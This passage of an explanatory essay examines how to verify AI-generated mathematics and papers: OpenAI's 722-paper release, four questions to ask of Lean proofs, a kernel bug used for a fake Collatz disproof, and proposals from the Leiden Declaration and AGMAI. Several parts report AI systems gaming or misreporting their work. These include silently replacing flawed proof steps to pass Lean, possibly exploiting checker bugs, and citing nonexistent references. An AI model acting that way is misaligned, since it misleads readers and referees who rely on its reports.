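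| Theorems with Lean code | 290 | Xena |
| Theorems whose code doesn't state the paper's main result | about 38 of the 290 | Xena |

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) write in *The Industrialization of Noise* that Lean verified 162 of the papers. That figure equals 22% of the total number of papers but 44% of the total number of problems, so it may be a count of problems.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Formalization would probably have caught the error, because Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign. But one error is too little evidence to compare error rates in papers with and without Lean code. By October 10, OpenAI had also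 repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal for research mathematics. Buzzard still counted three retractions on November 12.

OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release. OpenAI published little about how the model found the results. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. For nearly everything else, readers have a paper and perhaps some Lean code, but no reasoning trace or provenance record.

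### Does the Lean statement match the paper?

Buzzard gives four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code from an AI system, before calling a theorem correct because Lean checked it. The first is whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one.

Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He writes a Lean version that covers all natural numbers a, b and c. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and if a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed. Whoever writes the statement has to add that a, b and c are positive.

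This mistake is fairly safe, since Lean should reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy, like leaving out "both greater than 1" when formalizing Cole's result, is more dangerous because Lean accepts the proof.

A mathematician who knows Lean can spot either mistake in a couple of lines, but other statements take far more reading. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. By contrast, the release's proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region has a nine-line Lean statement, because Mathlib already defines the function.

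The longest example is about the finite simple groups, from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. A classification theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the theorem. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

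Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably omit a group that exists, and then no valid proof could show that the list was complete. But a valid proof could still exist if a definition were too broad. For example, if one family accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would still accept a proof of it.

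For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release, or 13%, the code doesn't attempt to prove the main claim. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. A journal that merely required "Lean code" would still have accepted all 38.

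As of November 12, nobody had systematically compared the release's formal statements with its papers. Buzzard had no reason to expect mismatches, but experience elsewhere suggests they are common. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI models applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six proof checkers accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

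Software can help a reader find such mismatches but can't settle whether a formal statement matches the informal question. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calls the reason the grounding regress. A machine can check the statement only against a formal version of the question, which someone has to supply. That version then needs its own check against the informal question, and so on until a person judges that some formal statement has the intended meaning.

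A correct statement also doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. An AI system that is trying to get a proof past Lean can repair or replace a bad step without reporting the change. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this kind of mismatch affects OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The theorem can still be true, because Lean checks the Lean version of the argument, but a journal publishes the written one.

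### Does the code compile?

To compile a proof, a reader runs all of its code through Lean, which reports an error if a step fails. This is routine for a short file, but Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before he could confirm that the code compiled.

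Few referees have such a machine, but renting one is affordable. At the 5 cents per core-hour assumed earlier for the Pythagorean triples proof, 96 cores cost about $5 an hour, or $115 a day. Reading definitions costs more. An expert who reads 100 lines an hour would need 56 hours for the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups, which comes to $2,800 at $50 an hour.

Lean code may stop compiling when a new version of Lean is released. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped working under the newest version, although nobody had changed them. A journal would therefore need authors to record which versions of Lean and its libraries they used, much as economists have to list the software in their replication packages.

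### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code may compile and end in a theorem that looks right but means something else, because Lean lets authors define their own terms. For example, an AI system could give "prime" a different meaning hundreds of files earlier, and the final theorem would then be about different numbers.

A program called Comparator guards against this. Someone other than the prover writes a short challenge file that contains the intended statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem has exactly this statement, including the definitions it depends on, so a nonstandard definition of "prime" would cause a mismatch. It also checks which axioms the proof uses and rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel.

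Axioms need checking because an author can add new ones. Anyone could declare the desired theorem to be an axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and this appears in the list as an extra axiom. Mathematicians normally allow three:

- propext treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- Quot.sound lets an author group equivalent objects and treat them as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are when fractions are built from pairs of whole numbers.
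- Classical.choice picks a member of any collection that isn't empty, without giving a rule for the choice.

Lean's logical rules assume slightly more than ordinary mathematics does. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set, is free of them too. Few people who doubt an AI-written proof are likely to be worried about this assumption.

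Comparator is useful only if the challenge file states the right theorem. OpenAI's repository already contains files for such comparisons, but the one for Lech's conjecture states Corollary 5.4, so a match would confirm the corollary without checking the conjecture itself.

The Riemann Hypothesis shows how well this can work when a formal statement already exists. The hypothesis says where the zeros of the zeta function lie, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had produced with Claude. Mathlib already had a formal statement that experts had checked. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent programs, including Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly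 that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only the usual three. The two communities certified the statement and the proof within about a day of the release.

Even Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis once needed correction. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition assigns one. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point. People found and fixed this problem years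 before any proof arrived, when no author was waiting for a decision.

### Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks every proof, so a bug in it can let a false theorem through. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace any odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof, but it was invalid.

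Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the bug concerned definitions of nested data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles these by building a simpler helper type. If the original type had a parameter that its data never used, the helper omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. An author could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove a contradiction. The trick was used to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, but it could also have "proved" it, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

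Kiran Gopinathan reduced the fake disproof to a few essential steps and reported the bug on July 28. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. The bug affected the official kernel and lean4lean, a second checker that copies how the kernel handles these definitions. An author could trigger it only with special code that sent a definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal interface would have caught the meaningless expression, so an honest proof was unlikely to trigger it.

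More worryingly, the disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker meant to catch this kind of error. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. He argued that storing proofs for a second checker is a burden, and that it doesn't help if that checker fails too.

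De Moura's account is more favorable to the second checker, nanoda. It did examine the part that Lean skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old copy with an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed. The fake proof needed both bugs. After the incident, an OpenAI researcher used a cybersecurity AI to search Lean's kernel and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. This doesn't fully answer Paulson, because these bugs were found through a deliberate search, but it shows that a second checker can catch errors the first one misses.

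Bugs outside the kernel can mislead readers too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a fault in how Lean handles pieces of text to make a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear with blue check marks. The fault was in every stable version through 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Partly for this reason, it helped that he also ran checkers written by other people, including one in a different programming language.

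Nobody has shown that an AI system would exploit such a bug on its own. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has seen agents do so only when asked. However, Kumar couldn't rule out that his model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Mark Adams advised auditors of the Kepler proof to assume malicious intent, and his advice applies here too.

Lean's developers have since made that advice easier to follow. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that reruns a proof through the official kernel and four others. Under Joachim Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still make it fail, so the developers translated it into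 another language to make the same failure in both versions very unlikely.

Size may be a bigger obstacle. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Tau Ceti has more than 3 million, and one theorem's code exceeds 50 million. De Moura says that the current way of running outside checkers doesn't work at that size, and Lean users are proposing libraries of a billion lines or more. Computers will probably be able to check that much code eventually, but people can't read that many definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

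### The case against relying on Lean

Some critics think that the four questions miss the purpose of a proof. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, question it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work. Computer scientists were then trying to prove that programs were correct. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis objected that nobody would ever read those long mechanical proofs closely enough to give them the same standing. DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to OpenAI's release under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

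Specification is the problem of stating the right claim. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its interior has twice as many of each, so the total is 4. For a picture frame, the total is 0. Euler had not excluded such shapes because mathematicians had no words for the properties that distinguish them. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and argument to find the right definition.

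DeMillo and Lipton are right that Lean can't decide which definition people should want, but the example partly supports formalization. A Lean proof of Euler's formula would have required a definition of "solid", and the proof would have failed if that definition had included picture frames. Without such a proof, Euler's readers had to discover the missing condition themselves.

DeMillo and Lipton point out a regress in checking proofs, since a reader has to trust Lean's kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system, and even the AI system that wrote the argument. They cite the summer's bugs and OpenAI's withdrawn papers as evidence that this chain of trust is fragile. They also warn that a single contradiction in a shared library could support any number of false theorems.

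Parts of this argument are weak. Readers don't need to trust the AI system, since Lean checks the proof however the system found it. The withdrawn papers had no Lean code, so they are evidence of what can go wrong without it. DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean, but de Moura traced it to two unrelated bugs. The danger to shared libraries is real, but anyone can recheck a library after fixing a kernel. There is no comparable way to recheck the many human papers that cite a false lemma.

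DeMillo and Lipton's case about utility is much stronger. They say that even if the statement is right and the software is flawless, an unreadable proof conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. A student can't learn a technique from it or adapt the idea to another problem. They would prefer that AI companies choose one interesting theorem and send someone to a mathematics meeting to explain it and answer questions.

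Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects on different grounds. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he says he believes results that Lean has verified, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives in only when forced to. Lean can fill the skeptic's role, but Friedman doesn't think he knows a theorem until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

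This standard is demanding, and mathematicians rarely meet it for the theorems they cite. They usually rely on the author's reputation and on referees whose names and reports they never see. Even if trusting Lean is an appeal to authority, anyone can test that authority by rerunning the check or using a different checker. A journal also doesn't need every reader to be personally convinced before it publishes. Friedman's argument is a good reason for mathematicians to keep studying proofs, but it gives editors little reason to ignore Lean.

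### What people still have to read

The usual reply to these critics is that machine checking greatly reduces what people have to read. Fukui argues that readers now have to trust the statement, the definitions and a small kernel that anyone can rerun, rather than the whole proof. For the Riemann Hypothesis, people had to read a short statement instead of 17 million lines, but the classification of finite simple groups still requires them to read thousands of lines. The reduction is largest for famous problems that can already be stated using Mathlib, and may be small for a paper that introduces a new theory.

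Fukui's experience is a rare example of a journal asking for formalization and an author complying. In 2026 Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a 60-page proof about magic squares, grids in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. He believed he had shown that a 3 × 3 magic square can't consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the proof was very unlikely to be correct but didn't look for the error. Instead, the reviewer advised him to formalize it in Lean with the help of AI agents and publish the result before submitting the paper anywhere.

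Fukui had never used Lean, and the work took months. Lean accepted most of the argument, but one step failed. Fukui needed certain expressions never to equal a square number, and he had shown only that they weren't squares of other expressions. That wasn't enough. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but when t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Fukui found the mistake himself after Lean required him to write the missing claim as a separate assumption and he saw that his paper didn't prove it.

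To impose the requirement, the reviewer wrote one short note, and the author then spent several months meeting it, which is roughly the reverse of how refereeing usually divides the work. As a result, anyone who wants to continue can start from the one unproved claim instead of reading all 60 pages. A journal overwhelmed by AI-written proofs of famous problems could reasonably give every author the same advice.

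Fukui lists five questions that mathematics editors ask referees to answer: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. He thinks a proof checker settles the first and helps with the second. Referees would still have to judge the other three even if every submission came with perfect Lean code.

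Understanding is the hardest of these to speed up. Alpöge released the Riemann proof with a four-page note, in which he wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Within five days, other people had reduced the code from 17 million lines to about 113,000. An early guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and still assumed 13 of the needed facts without proof. On November 21, an editor could have accepted the theorem as true but would not have had a paper that a mathematician could learn from.

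## Mathematicians' proposals for releasing AI-generated proofs

In 2026 two groups proposed rules for releasing AI-generated proofs, and both want people to be able to learn from the proofs as well as check them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, appeared on June 2 and covers the whole field. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, followed on September 29 with a more specific list of rules for AI companies. OpenAI published its 722 papers a week later, so readers can compare that release with AGMAI's list.

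### The Leiden Declaration

The Declaration began at a conference in Leiden, in the Netherlands, in September 2025. Sloman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that many of the about 60 participants were worried about the growing number of proofs written partly or wholly by AI. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months on the text. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global organization, endorsed the Declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

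The working group starts from five values:

- Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and also explain why a result is true.
- Named authors take credit for their results and responsibility for their errors.
- Anyone with enough expertise can verify an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
- Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
- Mathematicians build up understanding and judgment, and decide for themselves which questions to study.

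Readers can independently verify a proof even if the model that produced it is secret, because they need only the proof. An announcement without a paper gives them nothing to verify. Sloman gives the example of Google DeepMind, which announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems but didn't publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal for more than a year.

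Like most publishers, the working group wants authors to disclose their AI use and take full responsibility for the result. It also wants them to list proof assistants and other software, and to say in the paper if they can't trace where the ideas behind an AI-generated result came from. To help referees, authors should give precise references and supply formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate".

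The working group asks mathematical societies and research funders to set standards that match the risks of automated work. It suggests they might require a human description of the central argument, formal verification when appropriate, cross-checks between theory and computation, or outside review before submission. It also says societies should insist on peer-reviewed publication instead of press releases and blog posts. To reduce researchers' dependence on AI companies, it wants government-funded computing facilities and public laboratories independent of industry.

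The working group gives its least specific advice to AI companies. It says their collaborations with mathematicians should meet at least the standards that apply to everyone else, and their employees should be free to speak openly about company policies. It doesn't specify what a company should publish alongside a proof from a model that outsiders can't use.

An institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, which endorsed the Declaration, calls its recommendations "intentionally modest". An editor who wanted to turn them into a rule would still have to decide when formal verification is appropriate. The blogger profbachman objects in *The Leiden Declaration* that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. The demand for peer-reviewed publication may be an example, since anyone can verify a complete Lean proof even if no journal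 accepts it. But peer review serves other values on the list, such as judging significance.

### What the September recommendations ask for

On September 21, OpenAI announced in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had already signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they and OpenAI agreed to set up an independent group instead. Its nine members take no payment from AI companies. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality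 requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

AGMAI asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results and received more than 600 replies. It says its recommendations have the support of "a clear plurality" of respondents, which could be less than half. People chose whether to reply, so the survey may not represent mathematicians in general.

AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest of its advice is for companies that continue, and it depends on whether anyone understands the proof.

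If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual process applies. The mathematician posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal and gives talks about it. The talks also test whether the mathematician understands the paper, because the audience can ask questions. Such questions could have exposed the SODA authors who had never read their own paper.

If nobody understands the paper yet, AGMAI asks the company for much more:

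- a search of the literature, with citations to papers that first introduced the ideas, even if the model found those ideas independently
- a version that reads like an ordinary mathematics paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements
- a home in a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers, a record of changes and, ideally, space for comments
- the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost
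- a formal proof "as far as possible", including a challenge file for Comparator, or a clear statement of what remains unformalized
- an account of how the company chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve

Of these items, the formal proof is the strongest evidence that the theorem is true. The others help people understand the result, credit earlier work or judge the model. Credit has been a problem. In one round of tests on research problems, AI models left out many citations, and a mathematician involved told Scientific American that if a human had done this, "one might call it plagiarism".

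### Why failed attempts matter

The number of problems a model failed to solve affects how much readers should trust a proof that nobody has checked, though it doesn't change whether that proof is correct. Suppose a model solves 300 of the problems it tries and has a 2% chance of producing a convincing false proof for each of the others. If it tried 400 problems, it would produce about two false proofs. If it tried 4,000, it would produce about 74, and about a fifth of the published papers would be wrong. Readers who saw only the papers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

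Lean should reject all 74 false proofs, so the count matters most for papers without a formal proof. It also helps in judging the model. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions it announced in August, which would be a success rate of 2%. The October release contains results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues point out that this is far below the 45% OpenAI had reported earlier.

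Comparing these rates is risky because the problems may differ in difficulty. A company can raise its success rate by adding easy problems, so AGMAI also asks how the company chose its problems.

Failures also raise the cost. Leech and colleagues estimate $100 to $1,000 in computing for one result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total would be $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

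### What OpenAI released

OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice and public recommendations. The table compares AGMAI's requests with OpenAI's statement and with Leech and colleagues' review of the release.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release on October 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Declined |
| Credit earlier work and write readable papers | A procedure for citations; a promise of better citations and exposition in future releases |
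| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with a procedure for revisions; the company was still exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Name the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| Publish prompts and a summary of the reasoning | Both, for ten proofs |
| Give the time and estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours per result |
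| Formalize as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, with more promised |
| Count the failures and explain the choice of problems | About 4,000 problems tried, 372 with a result |
| Fund human understanding through independent nonprofits | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, with details to follow |

OpenAI said most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. It could easily have published those prompts, even for several hundred problems. The company may have been reluctant to publish summaries of the model's reasoning because they might reveal more about an unreleased system than the prompts would, but this is a guess.

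The failure count is more informative than a rumor, but mathematicians can't tell from the total whether the roughly 3,600 other problems were harder, or which problems the model failed to solve. AGMAI didn't ask for the names of the failed problems, but a list would be more useful than a total to anyone deciding what to work on.

The citations were at least good enough for some mathematicians to recognize their own influence. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that a trick of his, and two papers that use it, appear in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. His example alone can't show how complete the citations are across all 722 papers.

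OpenAI rejected the first request, saying that testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for those fields, and that it was working to release the model responsibly. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), some mathematicians question whether they can build on the results without the model. With access, they could measure how often the model produces false proofs, or test whether a small change in the problem makes the model fail.

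### Paying people to understand the proofs

AGMAI wants companies that release proofs nobody understands to support the work of understanding them, including financially. Part of the argument is about who bears the cost. If a mathematician spent three days on each of OpenAI's 722 papers, the work would take 2,166 days, or about ten years full-time, and cost roughly $870,000 at $50 an hour. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for the 372 results cost between $37,000 and $372,000, not counting failures. Three days is a guess, and reading several papers on the same problem would take less time per paper, but the human work could easily cost more than the computing.

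Mathematicians may also have little reason to explain AI-generated proofs unpaid. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the mathematician David Bessis imagined someone casually announcing a proof of a big problem on social media and asked what incentives people would then have to "sort out the mess". The person who explains an AI's proof can't claim to have solved the problem, and hiring committees mostly reward new theorems.

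AGMAI proposes that nonprofit institutions that already distribute research funding choose which projects receive the money. If the companies chose, they could steer mathematicians toward results that advertise their models. AGMAI would base the amount on the importance and complexity of the results.

OpenAI tried another approach on October 26, when it released further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand the results, and these experts also advised on how to release them. This gives mathematicians more say than they had on October 6, but the company still chose whom to ask, which is in some tension with AGMAI's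 principle that the community should lead the work.

### ProofForum: a public place to check proofs

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, has built a website where anyone can help check AI-generated proofs. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) compares it to GitHub, where programmers inspect and correct each other's code. Mathematicians can point out gaps, repair steps, add references, simplify an argument or certify that a proof seems correct. The site could record these contributions separately, so someone who spends a week repairing a proof gets credit.

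Trombetti also wants to stop researchers from repeatedly paying for the same computation. Before asking an AI system to work on a problem, they could look up what others have generated, what has failed and what nobody has checked. This information would be more useful than a company's total number of failures.

He has posted AI-generated papers on problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory, without checking every detail himself. Presenting them as finished publications would break the Leiden Declaration's rule on responsibility. Clearly labeled drafts do less harm because readers know that nobody has vouched for them.

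ProofForum would meet AGMAI's request for a repository that allows comments and is outside the companies' control. But it wouldn't create more experts, so if thousands of people post proofs and few read them, most will stay unchecked. Certification could also mislead readers if the people certifying a proof have only skimmed it, as some SODA reviewers did. A site could reduce that risk by asking each certifier to list the steps they checked.

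A registry called Palomar already records Lean-verified mathematics, but Trombetti, like DeMillo and Lipton, also wants proofs that people can learn from. In Trombetti's example, a mathematician who turns 50 pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument has made a real intellectual contribution.

### Delay, cost and enforcement

Meeting AGMAI's full list takes time, and while a company prepares its papers, other mathematicians may spend months on a problem that its model has already solved. AGMAI therefore wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and allows them to publish before formalization is complete if they state what is missing. OpenAI's release came 15 days after it announced that it had solved more than 100 problems. Formalization no longer has to take years, so the readable explanation will often take longest.

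Small groups could struggle with a list written for companies with large budgets. AGMAI aims its list at laboratories whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics, and a mathematician who understands an AI-assisted proof can follow the ordinary route. Someone who uses a chatbot to produce a proof that nobody understands fits neither description. That person can easily report the model and prompts, but may not be able to afford a formal proof. An editor would spend much less checking a formal proof than the submitter would spend producing it. Lean's public leaderboard already uses Comparator to verify submitted solutions automatically.

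In fields where Lean's libraries lack the necessary definitions, AGMAI suggests that a formal proof could assume standard results without proving them. This saves a great deal of work, but someone has to check that each assumption is stated correctly. Suppose an author assumes Fermat's Last Theorem but types "n is at least 2" instead of "n is at least 3". The assumption is then false, because 3² + 4² = 5², and Lean would accept a proof that used it to derive any statement, even a false one. An editor should therefore ask for a list of every assumed result and have a referee compare each one with its published source.

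Enforcement is the weakest part of both proposals. AGMAI has no power over any company, and OpenAI rejected its first request within a week. The working group behind the Declaration can ask mathematicians to consider a developer's conduct when they choose tools, but it can't require it. Journals can refuse papers, which matters to academics who need publications but much less to a company that can publish 722 papers on its own site and get worldwide attention the next day.

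Mathematicians have some leverage because companies need their help. OpenAI wanted outside experts to help people understand its October 26 results, and those experts could have asked for complete prompts or a better account of failures in return. Journals could request the easier items from ordinary authors by adding fields to the submission form for the model, the prompts and any unformalized steps. A field for failed attempts would be less useful, because an editor can't know how many problems an author tried.

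## AI systems that write empirical papers: tracing each claim to its evidence

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but no program can derive the effect of a drug. When an AI system writes an empirical paper, the most a journal can ask is that every claim lead back to its evidence. Suppose such a paper says that treatment X lowers marker Y, a substance in the blood, by 12%. A reader who wants to check that sentence needs:

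- the data, meaning each patient's measurements and not just the averages
- the code that turns those measurements into 12%
- the analytic choices, such as whether to drop patients who stopped taking X, and in which week to compare the groups
- the discarded analyses, because if X does nothing and the system tested 20 unrelated markers, there is a 64% chance that at least one would look statistically significant by luck
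- a source for each background statement, such as "high Y raises the risk of stroke"

Economics journals already collect data and code. The other items are harder to get, and an AI system can produce far more discarded analyses than a person.

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose that every claim in a paper, whether written by a human or an AI, should be traceable to its evidence. Each number must trace to a recorded output, each description of the method to the code that carries it out, and each citation to a real paper that supports the statement. Conclusions must follow from claims that meet these conditions. The researchers used part of this standard to audit 75 papers by five AI systems, including their own. Among the other four, up to 21% of a system's references didn't exist, and rerunning the code confirmed the reported score in as few as 42% of a system's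 papers. Their own system, which links each claim to a file as it writes, invented none of its 337 references, and its description of the method matched the code in 14 of 15 papers.

The builders of the winning system also designed the test, so outsiders should repeat the test. The audit covers scores, references, broken task rules and whether the method matches the code, which are the easiest parts to trace, but it does not check conclusions.

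### Kosmos and its audit

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, was an early system that linked every statement in its final report to evidence, either a publication or a notebook containing the code and its output. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyze the data while others search the literature, and a shared summary of their findings guides the next round. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

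To measure Kosmos's accuracy, its developers took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked expert scientists whether each was right. The experts didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited as support. They checked statements about the data by running their own analyses and statements about the literature by doing their own searches. For interpretations, they assumed that the report's findings were correct and judged whether the conclusion followed. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

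| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The sample had only 19 interpretations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The models behind Kosmos are also a year old, and a newer system would probably do better.

Kosmos is designed to give every statement a source, yet 21 of the 102 statements checked were wrong. The links to sources are still useful for finding out why. In one case, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. The expert found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and concluded that an agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Anyone who opened the linked notebook would probably spot the error.

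A faulty interpretation is harder to find by tracing a claim to its evidence. Kosmos compared the proportion of a certain type of fat in the brains of three groups of mice. It was 31.0% in mice that had cooled down, 30.0% in mice that had the same treatment but stayed warm, and 30.6% in untreated mice. Kosmos inferred that the brain remodels its membranes to cope with cold. The expert rejected this because the untreated mice fell in the middle, the change might be too small to matter, and other changes in the membrane could cancel it out. A reader could trace all three percentages to a notebook and confirm them, but the notebook wouldn't list the other explanations.

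Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. They know of no automated way to judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. A typical report contains three or four discoveries. Each discovery includes about 25 claims, which together rest on eight or nine agent runs. If an expert needed two hours to check each run, checking one report would take 48 to 72 hours.

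Background statements can also be wrong even when they cite a real paper. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) had 18 AI models extract details of experiments from papers on solar cells. For most of the proprietary models, the most common error was a value that was present but wrong. Models might attach a layer to the wrong device, or add test conditions that weren't in the paper. The researchers therefore measured how reliable each category of data was, and their system withholds claims that depend on the least reliable categories. A journal could ask for similar measurements, so that readers know how often a system misreads its sources.

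### What happened when AI papers went to reviewers

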